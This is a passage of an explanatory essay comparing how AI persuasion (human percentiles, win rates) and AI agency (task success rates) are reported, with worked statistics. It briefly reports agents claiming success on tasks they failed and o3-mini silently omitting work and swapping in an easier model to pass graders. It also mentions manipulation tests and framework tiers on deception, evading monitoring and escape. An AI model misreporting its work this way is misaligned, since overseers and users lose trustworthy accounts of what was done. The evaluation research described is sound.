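# Human parity versus task success: how reporting conventions affect comparisons of AI persuasion and AI agency

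## Two ways of saying how good an AI is

People who test artificial intelligence (AI) report their results in two main ways. Relative reporting compares the system with people, by stating whether it matches them, how often it beats them, or what share of them it outranks. Absolute reporting gives the share of attempts that meet a fixed standard, such as completing a task correctly from start to finish. Researchers who study AI persuasion, the use of machine-written text or conversation to change what people believe or do, mostly compare the system with people. Researchers who study AI agents, systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one, mostly count the tasks completed.

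In the system card (a safety report) released with its o3-mini model, OpenAI (2025) placed o3-mini and two sibling models within the 80th to 90th percentile of humans at persuasive argument. The humans were commenters on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it.

The agent result comes from AutomationBench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of office jobs that span several programs, built by the software company Zapier. A job might involve marking a deal as won in the sales database, finding the routing policy in an old email and notifying the right team. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page with a table of results from November 2026, shows Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2, with 53.9% of the tasks completed against 51.4%. On Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* in early December 2026, the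 best score in each business function ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and in operations.

Side by side, the results make persuasion look far ahead. Both are figures out of 100 where higher is better, and a percentile is easily read as a percentage score. The difference is 26 to 36 percentage points (pp), and it looks larger still because the persuasion figure is almost two years older than the agent figure. Persuasion also looks ahead when the year and company are the same. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 61% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with hidden tests, when it worked with OpenAI's internal tools. The launch version solved 39% in a simpler setup.

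OpenAI drew no such conclusion. It rated o3-mini "Medium" for both persuasion and autonomy, so a reader who looked only at the risk ratings would have seen no gap, even though the two percentages were far apart. Like the percentages, the ratings don't share a common scale. A "High" for persuasion required outdoing top human writers, while a "High" for autonomy required skill at open-ended machine-learning research.

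The most obvious problem with the comparison is that the percentages count different things. OpenAI defined its figure as the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model is rated more persuasive than a randomly chosen human reply. It is a share of pairs of replies, so 50% means that the model does as well as people. The AutomationBench figure is the share of tasks completed, so a model that scores 50% has failed half of them. That score doesn't show how people would have done on the same tasks.

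### The basic terms

To distinguish the terms, suppose an AI writes fifty letters in favour of a new tram line, fifty volunteers write one each, and a few hundred townspeople read the letters.

- The raw success rate is the share of attempts or tasks that meet a fixed standard, whatever people would score on them. Example: 12 of every 100 people who read an AI letter change their minds, a rate of 12%.
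- The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. Example: the volunteers' letters change 10 minds in every 100.
- Human parity means no detectable difference between the AI's result and the human baseline. Example: with so few readers, a statistician cannot tell 12% from 10%.
- The win rate is the probability that a randomly drawn AI output is judged better than a randomly drawn human output. Example: a judge who keeps drawing one letter from each pile prefers the AI's letter 70 times in 100.
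- The percentile among people is the share of a stated human group whose performance falls below the AI's. Example: the AI's letters change more minds, on average, than the letters of 40 of the 50 volunteers, which puts it at the 80th percentile.

All five lines could be true of the same letters. A newspaper could accurately report either that the AI fails to convince 88% of its readers or that it out-argues four in five volunteers. By these definitions, the OpenAI figure is a win rate, although OpenAI called it a percentile. The two can differ, as they do in the tram example.

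OpenAI's system card includes a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge on which a version of o3-mini without the final safety training answered 68% of the questions correctly. That might pass for a middling result on an agent benchmark, but here it was better than the scores of roughly four in five experts. An expert with a doctorate at the 80th percentile of the group scored 63%, while the experts' consensus answers scored 80%.

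The choice of convention can change which system ranks first. Anthropic's table gives two scores for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office assignments that end in spreadsheets, presentations or memos. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% against a fixed marking scheme, but trails it by 1785 to 1800 on Elo, a rating that rises with wins in head-to-head comparisons. Elo here compares models with other models rather than with people, but in either case meeting more of the listed requirements is a separate achievement from winning more comparisons.

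### What a success rate of one half depends on

Nobody can yet make the same translation for AutomationBench as for the laboratory test, because neither Zapier's leaderboard nor Anthropic's table includes a human baseline. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, reports a check that the tasks were solvable, in which even small models scored around 80 to 100% when given hints about which functions to call. This is good evidence that the tasks have solutions, but it doesn't show how many of them an office worker would finish from a single instruction, with no colleague to ask and with outdated records and near-duplicate names in the way. An agent that scored 54% would be far below workers who completed 95% of the tasks, but above workers who completed 40%.

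The success rate also depends on how hard the designers made the tasks. Shepard and Salimans wanted a test with room for improvement, so they took tasks that were too easy for the models of the day and made them harder, for instance by adding irrelevant data or hiding key facts behind further searches. In April 2026 the best model completed 9.9% of the resulting tasks. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 1.5%, but it scored 97% on a separate set of simple office tasks, the same general kind of work, which the designers kept as a check on their equipment.

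A coding benchmark shows the same dependence in finer steps. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described 150 programming tasks marked by whether the software's maintainers would accept the change. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the whole set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Researchers can similarly make a persuasion test harder or easier by picking stronger or weaker human writers as opponents.

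FrontierCode's headline number is a weighted quality score, with zero for any solution that a maintainer would reject outright. Lu and colleagues report the plain pass rate separately. The 49.1% that Anthropic lists for Fable 5.2 on version 2.0 of the test may therefore not mean that the model passed about half the tasks.

Strictness of marking matters as much as difficulty. Zapier gives credit only if a task passes every check. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing company, reports nearly 12,000 checks, and Zapier reports 657 tasks, so each task has about 18 checks on average. Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA* marks the same kind of work more leniently. It gives Gemini 4 Carbon 94% for the share of objectives achieved, and 77.8% after accounting for forbidden side effects, such as an email to the wrong team. Zapier's stricter rule gives the 53.9%. The effort settings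 behind these figures may differ, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. But a reader who saw only the 94% would be unlikely to conclude that agents lag behind.

### Three senses of maturity

The word "mature" makes the mistake easy because it can mean at least three things: how strong a capability is relative to people's, how reliably it meets a fixed standard, and what effect it has in real use.

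Relative reporting shows how an AI compares with people, and little else. OpenAI's summary used it this way, describing o3-mini's persuasion as human-level and adding that the model did not outperform top human writers. A system can have a high win rate at a task that neither it nor people do well. If most comments on a forum leave most readers unpersuaded, a system can beat nearly all of them without persuading most readers. OpenAI's raters graded how persuasive a reply was, so the win rate does not measure how many people changed their minds.

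An absolute success rate is evidence of an agent's reliability, but a single average leaves out much of what a user would want to know. A rate of 50% could mean that an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the others, or that it has an even chance on every task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimates each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

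An employer could make good use of an agent that never fails on a third of the work, if the employer knew which third. That is hard to know, and the agents' own reports are a poor guide. In Shepard and Salimans's tests of April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 reported success on 72% of the tasks it failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 91%. Two agents with the same success rate would differ greatly in reliability if only one flagged its failures.

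Neither convention is enough to show how effective an AI is in real use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined code changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. METR did not interpret this as a fundamental limit on the agents' abilities, since a human programmer could have revised the code after feedback and the agents could not. Still, a benchmark score of 60% does not mean that an agent would complete 60% of the work in real use.

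Tests of AI persuasion may also overstate its effect in ordinary use. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noted that the strongest persuasion in its study took place in long, information-dense conversations. It is unclear whether people would choose to have such conversations outside a study. A model could therefore match or beat human persuaders in the experiment but change few minds elsewhere, because few people would talk to it for long enough.

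### The question and its possible answers

How much of the apparent gap between persuasion and agency lies in the skills, and how much in the scales?

AI may really be better at persuasion than at agentic work. A persuasive reply is a single stretch of text, which is what language models produce, and one weak sentence seldom ruins it, whereas an AutomationBench job fails if one check in eighteen fails. If office workers could complete nearly all of those jobs under the same conditions, agents would be well below human level while persuasive models are at or above it, and that difference would remain however the results were reported.

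The reporting conventions may instead produce most of the gap between persuasion and agency. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, because a test that every model passes is of no use to them, and this keeps success rates low. Nothing similar holds down a win rate against ordinary commenters. On this view, swapping the conventions would shrink or reverse the gap. Persuasion would look weak if measured by how many minds it changed, and agents would look strong if ranked among human workers. Absolute figures for persuasion can also vary widely with the standard used. In a simulated con that OpenAI ran with another AI model as the victim, the version of o3-mini without final safety training obtained some payment in 79% of the conversations, but only 9% of the money on offer.

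A more sceptical answer is that neither number measures maturity, so there was no need to compare them, whatever causes the gap. A win rate doesn't show how often people change their minds, a benchmark score doesn't show whether anyone can use the work, and both come from settings that the researchers arranged. This answer is compatible with the other two. Whether persuasion is ahead relative to human performance or its lead disappears on a shared scale, finding out what these systems change in the world would still require counting votes changed, money given and code accepted.

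## How developers and evaluators report the two skills

OpenAI's o3-mini system card of January 2025 gives results on both scales for o3-mini and for o1, a model from December 2024. Both models ranked in the 80th to 90th percentile of Reddit commenters at persuasive argument, and o1 solved 48% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified.

### The ChangeMyView test

The percentile comes from a test that OpenAI built around those commenters' forum, r/ChangeMyView, which has 4 million members. A poster, for instance one who thinks that guests should take their shoes off by default, awards a "delta" to any reply that shifts their view. OpenAI turned this into a test in four steps:

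1. It collected existing posts, together with persuasive replies that people had written to them. These replies are the human baseline.
2. It prompted each model to write a reply that would persuade the original poster.
3. Human raters read a post with a reply from either a person or a model, and graded how persuasive the reply was, from 1 to 5.
4. From 3,000 such evaluations, OpenAI worked out the model's win rate against the human replies, which it reported as a percentile.

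Only the order of the grades counts in that last step. If people's replies mostly earned 2s and the model's mostly earned 3s, the percentile would be high, and it would be just as high with 4s and 5s. The forum's own record of changed minds, the deltas, couldn't fill the gap, because the original posters had never read the models' replies. (A separate team got round this with a covert field test on the forum.)

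The percentile is still useful for following progress. *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, from Ars Technica, reports that GPT-3.5 ranked in the 38th percentile, o1-mini in the 77th and o1 in the high 80s. OpenAI reserved the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for results far above the 95th percentile and saw no such results.

OpenAI also ran persuasion tests without human persuaders. In one, people picked the more persuasive of two short political messages from different models. Messages from o1 beat those from GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, 53.3% of the time. In a game called MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, such as "crate", without GPT-4o working out the codeword. The version of o3-mini without final safety training won 73% of these conversations. This figure and the 79% from the simulated con are raw success rates,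 and neither comes with a score for a human player. OpenAI labelled both games "contextual", and its summary of o3-mini's persuasion mentioned only the comparison with human writing.

### Autonomy in the same system card

For autonomy, OpenAI mostly reported raw success rates. With OpenAI's internal tools, o3-mini scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified, which helped make it the company's first model rated Medium for autonomy. This means o1 was rated lower, although it had outscored o3-mini by 9 percentage points in the simpler setup. Changing the tools affected o3-mini's score by more than this gap between the two models.

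OpenAI also asked the models to reproduce code changes that its own employees had made. Both versions of o3-mini scored 0%. The company suspected that confusion about the format caused much of this, since the model kept calling a tool that did not exist. Employees had already completed every task, but as with AutomationBench, this shows only that people can do the tasks, not how often they succeed.

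On some longer tasks, such as setting up a server to run a particular language model, o3-mini occasionally passed the automatic grader. OpenAI's staff read through those attempts and did not count the passes, because o3-mini had left out major parts of the work without saying so. In several cases, it had substituted an easier model for the one requested.

One of the autonomy tests, MLE-bench, has a raw success rate that already includes a comparison with people. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build machine-learning models and win medals based on their rank among the entrants. OpenAI counted how often an AI agent did well enough for at least a bronze medal. With ten attempts at each competition, o1-preview did so in 37% of them.

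Outside persuasion and autonomy, OpenAI often reported both success rates and human baselines. For ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting faulty laboratory procedures, it recruited 19 scientists with doctorates to answer the same 108 questions as the models. The median scientist scored 42%, while o3-mini scored 23%. On BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory troubleshooting, o3-mini reached the expert baseline with a score of about 38%, which would have been below the median scientist's score on ProtocolQA.

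### How OpenAI worded the risk levels

The split between the two conventions was already present in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a set of rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. OpenAI defined four levels of risk for each skill. In shortened form:

| Level | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Takes single actions on explicit instruction |
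| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing or conversation, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks in a simple codebase |
| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a production codebase |
| Critical | Can convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Survives and copies itself with little help, escapes with its own weights, or does AI research fully autonomously |

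The autonomy levels list things a model can do, without reference to how well people do them. The persuasion levels compare the model with human persuaders or their work, except for Critical, an absolute standard that requires the model to be able to convince almost anyone to act against their interests. A model could be more persuasive than any person has ever been and still not meet that standard.

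OpenAI compared models' persuasive skill with people's because strong persuasion is rare and takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation on a doorstep or a polished podcast. A model can produce everything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. OpenAI likened a Medium model to a large, very cheap and moderately skilled workforce. If the danger is that machines will replace paid persuaders, the threshold should be set at the human level, even if those persuaders rarely succeed.

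The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently made a prediction in similar terms. The Decoder reported that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. His forecast measured both abilities against humans, so its ordering did not result from a mismatch of scales, although the forecast itself is not evidence that he was right.

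OpenAI's illustrative scorecard, which had placeholders instead of results, contained a better way of reporting persuasion than the one the company later used. One proposed test would measure how often model-written and human-written articles changed people's political beliefs. Others would count donations to charity or installations of a browser extension. Several of these tests would have produced both a raw success rate and a human baseline. A few proposed tests had no human persuader, such as one that counted how many employees gave up their login details after a phishing email from the model. Almost all the proposed autonomy measures were plain success rates, such as the share of freelance jobs a model could complete.

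The ChangeMyView percentile is reasonable evidence that a model has reached Medium, which is about matching typical human writing. It is poor evidence about High, because a reply could be more persuasive than 99% of the replies on a Reddit forum and still have far less effect than someone who changes opinion across a country.

### Persuasion leaves the framework

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under these rules on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse.

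Under its revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not discuss them one by one. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

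One critic told Fortune (2025) that the decision looked like a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous safety researcher from outside OpenAI found it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. The researcher added that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk that AI will help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack.

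The removal is weak evidence about how good the models were at persuasion. OpenAI gave no sign that it thought they had become worse or stopped improving. It described the categories it kept as areas with "mature evaluations", but "mature" there describes the tests, not the skills. Not every developer followed OpenAI. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, still assessed persuasion as one of five main dimensions of risk.

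The same revision added human comparisons to the thresholds for agents. OpenAI split autonomy into several categories and kept full tracking for one of them, AI self-improvement. A model now reaches the High threshold if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024.

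OpenAI covered persuasion again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. One of the framework's four risk categories is harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework sets three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI called its approach "exploratory" and argued that monitoring models after release may address the risk better than testing them beforehand.

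The tiers for loss of control explicitly compare models with people. A tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, a tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to an expert, and a tier 3 model is better than the best experts at most complex projects. The tiers also cover the ability to deceive and to evade monitoring. By 2026, OpenAI had therefore reversed its 2023 wording, describing agents by comparison with human experts and setting no levels for persuasion.

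### Test results in 2026

The results for agents changed less than the thresholds. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), one test of AI self-improvement consists of 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. Experienced researchers had needed hours to days to fix each bug, but there is no figure for how many a researcher would fix if given the same set. OpenAI considered this absolute score to be below its indicative threshold for High, a level it defines relative to a research engineer.

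Another of Astra's tests does have a human score. In NanoGPT, an agent has to speed up the training of a small language model, and its score is the share of the original training time that it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the original. A score of 100% would require training the model in no time, so 72.38% leaves less room for improvement than it would on an ordinary exam.

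MLE-Bench Revised, an updated version of the competition test, is scored in percentiles, but the ranking includes no people. OpenAI used a system with a large computing budget to generate a range of strong solutions, then ranked each new solution among them. A reader used to persuasion results could easily mistake the score for a percentile among people.

The largest exception among persuasion studies is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India without comparing it to human persuaders. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with the model for at least five exchanges, while others turned over information cards. Both the model and the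 cards favoured one side. Afterwards, participants rated their belief again and decided whether to commit to an action in principle, and then whether to commit money.

With this design, researchers can tell whether talking with the model moves people more than reading one-sided cards does, but not whether a human campaigner would have moved them further. Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour in the experiment, and that the results differed between subjects and between countries. A single percentile for persuasion would hide such differences.

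The table lists the main tests discussed so far. People who only judge or receive a message do not count as a human baseline.

| Document and test | Skill | Human baseline? | Raw success rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini system card: ChangeMyView | Persuasion | Yes, replies by forum members | No |
| Same: MakeMePay (the simulated con) and MakeMeSay | Persuasion of another AI | No | Yes, 79% and 73% |
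| Same: SWE-bench Verified | Agency | No | Yes, 61% with internal tools |
| Same: MLE-bench | Agency | Indirectly, through the medal standard | Yes, 37% for o1-preview with ten attempts |
| Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro | Persuasion and manipulation | No, information cards instead | Changes in belief and behaviour, compared with the cards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: research debugging | Agency | Only the time that the original fixes took | Yes, 78.05% |
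| Same: NanoGPT | Agency | Yes, the best human score | A score for time saved, with no pass mark |

OpenAI's main results from the o1 and o3-mini period fit the contrast between persuasion measured relative to people and agency measured in absolute terms well, but the 2026 documents fit it only in part. Agent results are still mostly raw success rates, but the thresholds for agents are now defined relative to people, and DeepMind's largest manipulation study does not compare AI with people.

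### Why persuasion researchers compare with people

An automated test can check whether code works, but not whether an argument has changed a reader's mind. Akbulut and colleagues made this point about manipulation, which they treat as a harmful kind of persuasion. Manipulation succeeds only if a person's view changes, so a test without people can show little more than what a model attempts. They also found that the frequency of manipulative tactics in a model's messages did not consistently predict whether the messages worked, so an automatic count of tactics could not replace human participants.

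Using people solves that problem, but the share of readers who change their minds still depends heavily on the subject and the readers. An argument about shoes in the hallway will probably win over more people than an equally good argument about abortion. A rate of 12% on its own could come from a strong argument on a hard subject or a weak one on an easy subject. If people and models write about the same subjects for the same raters, much of this effect cancels out.

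Persuasion is also often a contest. A voter hears from both campaigns and a jury from both lawyers, and the side with the better persuader gains even if most listeners don't change their minds. A political party deciding whether to replace its writers with a model needs to know which persuades better. OpenAI's argument about cheap labour is also a reason to compare models with humans.

Convenience is another reason to compare models with people. The ChangeMyView test used replies that forum members had already written for free. But such a comparison is only as informative as the choice of people, so some researchers now audit human baselines.

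### Why agent testers count completed tasks

A user who gives an agent a job needs the job done. A payment sent to the wrong supplier is still a problem for the user, even if most clerks would have made the same mistake. The raw success rate is also more useful for planning than a comparison with humans, because it roughly indicates how much work will come back unfinished, at least when the test tasks resemble the user's own.

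Automatic checking makes this rate easy to measure again for each new model. In 2025, OpenAI gave more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with slower expert studies to confirm the results. A test like ChangeMyView is hard to repeat that often because every new model needs new grades from human raters. The preference for automation may therefore have contributed to the removal of persuasion, although OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

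Human baselines for agents are expensive because the tasks are long and the people have to be skilled. If five researchers each tried all 41 of OpenAI's research bugs and spent eight hours on each, the baseline would take 1,640 hours, which is most of a working year for one person. The researchers would also have to be new to the bugs. By comparison, if reading and grading a Reddit reply took two minutes, 3,000 grades would take 100 hours, and the raters would need no special training. OpenAI will pay for experts when the questions are short, as it did with the 19 scientists who took ProtocolQA.

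## What percentiles, win rates and success rates measure

When a study tests both people and a model, researchers can usually state the result as a percentile, a win rate or a difference in points. All three can be correct, yet one may suggest a slight advantage and another total dominance. Success rates can mislead in a different way, by making an agent look weak on tasks where people would do no better.

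### The win-rate formula

Suppose the persuasiveness scores of AI messages and of human messages each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). When one message of each kind is drawn at random, the AI wins if its score minus the human score is above zero.

The average result is the mean of the AI scores minus the mean of the human scores. The spread of the result is larger than the spread of either set, because luck enters with both draws. Statisticians measure spread by the standard deviation (SD) or by its square, the variance, and when the draws are independent the two variances add up. The difference also follows a bell curve, and the win rate is the share of that curve above zero:

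win rate = Φ( (mean of AI − mean of humans) / √(variance of AI + variance of humans) )

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and SD 1, that lies below x. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

The psychologists McGraw and Wong introduced this statistic in 1992, and Ruscio and Gera (2013) recommend measures like it partly because they are easy to interpret. The statistics handout *CL* works through McGraw and Wong's example, which compares the heights of young men and women. The men average 69.7 inches with an SD of 2.8, and the women average 64.3 inches with an SD of 2.6. Dividing the 5.4-inch difference by √(2.8² + 2.6²), which is about 3.8, gives 1.41. The probability that a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman is therefore Φ(1.41), or 92%.

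A man of average height is 5.4/2.6 = 2.08 SDs above the women's mean, which puts him at the 98th percentile of women. This differs from the win rate because the percentile depends only on how much women's heights vary, while the win rate also depends on how much men's heights vary.

When results are pass or fail and a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 50% plus half the difference between the two success rates. In the tram example, with 12 and 10 minds changed in every 100, the AI's win rate on minds changed is only 51%. The 70% win rate from the judge came from comparing the letters themselves, and a reader can find one letter clearly better without being persuaded by either. By the same rule, an agent that completes 54% of its tasks would have a win rate of about 30% against workers who complete 95%, and 57% against workers who complete 40%.

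### One lead, stated five ways

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a text conversation moved people's agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. AI moved agreement 8.2 points further than laypeople did.

Turning that lead into a percentile or a win rate requires a measure of spread, either between persuaders or between single conversations. Persuaders differ in skill, so some would have better averages than others even over thousands of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues put this spread at about 0.7 points, pooled across the groups they tested. Single conversations vary much more, because some listeners are stubborn and others are already half convinced. The standard deviation of 20 points used here for single conversations is an assumption, chosen to show the arithmetic.

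With a standard deviation (SD) of 20 points for both AI and human conversations, the win rate is Φ(8.2/√(20² + 20²)) = Φ(0.29), or 61%. In the other 39% of pairs of conversations, the layperson's listener moves further than the AI's. But laypeople's averages have an SD of only 0.7 points, so the AI's average is nearly 12 SDs (8.2/0.7) above the typical layperson's and higher than practically every individual's. This is consistent with the study's own estimates. None of its 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's, and the predicted chance that a new persuader would beat the AI was below 0.1% in every group.

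Averages vary less than single conversations because good and bad luck partly cancel. If one conversation has an SD of 20 points, the average of n conversations has a chance error of 20/√n. The laypeople held about eight conversations each, so luck alone would spread their averages by about 7 points, ten times the estimated spread in skill. Ranking them by these raw averages would put the AI at about the 88th percentile, with the lucky laypeople above it. Hackenburg and colleagues instead used a model that separates skill from luck and pulls people's extreme results towards the group's average. That is the right choice for measuring skill, but it means that even a percentile "among people" depends on how the analyst handles luck.

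| How to state the lead | Spread used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra movement on the 100-point scale | None | 8.2 points |
| Win rate, one AI conversation against one human conversation | 20 points each | 61% |
| AI's average, ranked among single human conversations | 20 points | 66th percentile |
| AI's average, ranked among laypeople's raw averages | About 7 points | 88th percentile |
| AI's average, ranked among laypeople by estimated skill | 0.7 points | Above the 99th percentile |

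The win rate depends on the assumed SD of 20 points. It would be 72% with an SD of 10 points and 59% with 25, but neither would bring it level with the figure in the last row. The 0.7 figure for the spread in skill is also uncertain. For the elite debaters, the model estimated no spread, so the researchers substituted the pooled figure. If the true spread among laypeople were three times as large, the AI would still be almost 4 SDs above their average.

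A win rate also depends on what counts as one output. If a campaign compared the average of 100 AI conversations with the average of 100 human ones, the AI's win rate would rise from 61% to about 99.8%, because averaging would remove most of the luck. The single-conversation figure is useful for judging how one chat is likely to go, but the 8.2 points are more useful to a campaign with thousands of conversations.

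### The middle and the ends of the percentile scale

Against the elite debaters, the AI's lead was 4.6 points instead of 8.2. On the same assumptions, the smaller lead lowers its win rate from 61% to 56%, but its percentile hardly changes and is still above the 99th.

Most people are near the middle of a bell curve, so a small improvement there moves someone past many others, while near the top almost nobody is left to pass. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th takes an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation. Moving from the 99th to the 99.9th takes three times as much, although it adds less than one percentile point.

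OpenAI's results on the Reddit forum show the effect. They rose from the 38th percentile to the 77th, and then to the high 80s with o1. The first step is 39 percentile points and the second, if "high 80s" means 88, is 11. Applying the inverse of Φ converts these steps to 1.04 and 0.44 SDs. The second step is therefore more than two fifths as large as the first in SDs, but less than a third as large in percentile points. It also took about three months, compared with about two years for the first, so the smaller rise in percentile does not show that progress had slowed. From the 88th percentile, o1 would have needed another 0.47 SDs to reach the 95th.

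These conversions are approximate. Because OpenAI's figure is a win rate, the unit here is the standard deviation of the difference between a model's reply and a human one. Raters had only five grades to choose from, so there must have been many ties. If two sets of replies were equally good and their grades were spread evenly from 1 to 5, a fifth of the pairs would tie and each side would win 40%. A 50% win rate therefore means parity only if ties count as half a win.

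### How the choice of tasks sets a success rate

Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare candidates and questions on one scale, gives a simple formula for the effect of difficulty. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies its most basic version, the Rasch model, to coding agents:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. Now suppose an agent is exactly as able as the people who take the same test, and both face harder and harder tasks.

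| Difficulty of the tasks | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below their ability | 73% | 73% |
| 1 unit above | 27% | 27% |
| 3 units above | 5% | 5% |

The agent is at human parity in every row. It would score 5% on a benchmark of only the hardest tasks, and without a human baseline most readers would conclude that it was far below human level.

The exact percentages assume that success falls with difficulty at a standard rate. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable slope. With a slope of 2, the rates would be 88%, 12% and 0.2%, and parity would still hold.

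Difficulty also affects how large a real gap in ability appears. Suppose the agent is one unit less able than people. It would score 88% on tasks that people complete 95% of the time, 27% where people score 50%, and 2% where people score 5%. The gaps in scores are 7, 23 and 3 percentage points, although the difference in ability is the same. Finding such a gap requires a human baseline, but the percentage points alone don't show how large the difference in skill is.

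A real benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so its score also depends on the mix. If 80 tasks in 100 were one unit below an agent's ability and the other 20 were three units above it, the agent would score 59%. With the proportions reversed, it would score 18%. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark score as an average of performance over the difficulties that the designers happened to include. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks, including agent tests. In ten of them, the questions' difficulty would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the full range to be evenly spread. Sun and colleagues argue that an even spread is a sensible default when nobody knows which difficulties matter most, though it isn't the right target for every purpose.

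They also show that a benchmark can miss progress entirely. If a model improves only on tasks of a difficulty the benchmark doesn't include, its score may not change, no matter how many times the tester repeats the run.

*CWE-bench* (2026) tested agents on 250 defensive computer security tasks, with four attempts per agent at each task. On the task of median difficulty, a Rasch model predicts success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% for three tiers of agents. By the formula, these rates put the strongest tier 1.2 units above the task's difficulty, the middle tier 0.4 above and the weakest 0.3 below. The formula would give 31%, 17% and 9% on a task two units harder, and 96%, 92% and 84% on one two units easier. The strongest tier's lead over the weakest would shrink from 35 points on the median task to 12 on the easier one.

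For 66 of the tasks, even the strongest agent's predicted chance of success was below one half. On a benchmark of only those 66 tasks, every agent would have failed most of the time, though the agents were the same.

The formula simplifies a good deal. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that estimated difficulty can include how strictly a task is marked, how familiar it is, random noise, and whether anyone could complete it at all. An agent's estimated ability likewise includes the quality of its tools. Even so, the model's predictions separated successes from failures well in that study. In 94% of pairs of one success and one failure, the model had given the success the higher chance.

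People and AI systems may also find different things hard, in which case one difficulty scale can't serve both. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this objection in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, but answer that the errors of people and AI systems are correlated, provided difficulty is measured well. A correlation still allows many exceptions, so an agent at parity on average could be well ahead of people on one task and well behind on another.

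A low success rate alone therefore doesn't show that an agent performs worse than people. An agent can also match people and still be unreliable. If both succeed 5% of the time, the agent fails 19 times in 20. A study can also find parity because it is too small to detect a difference, as in the tram example. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two sets of letters, researchers would need about 3,800 readers for each set.

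### Norm-referenced and criterion-referenced tests

Education researchers have argued about the same choice since the 1960s. The psychologist Robert Glaser had tested bomber crews during the Second World War, mainly to pick the best trainees for a limited number of places. According to James Popham's article for teachers, *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (ASCD, 2014), Glaser changed his mind after the war, while working on teaching materials that he and his colleagues revised until nearly every student learned the subject. The students' scores were then so close together at the top that ranking them was pointless.

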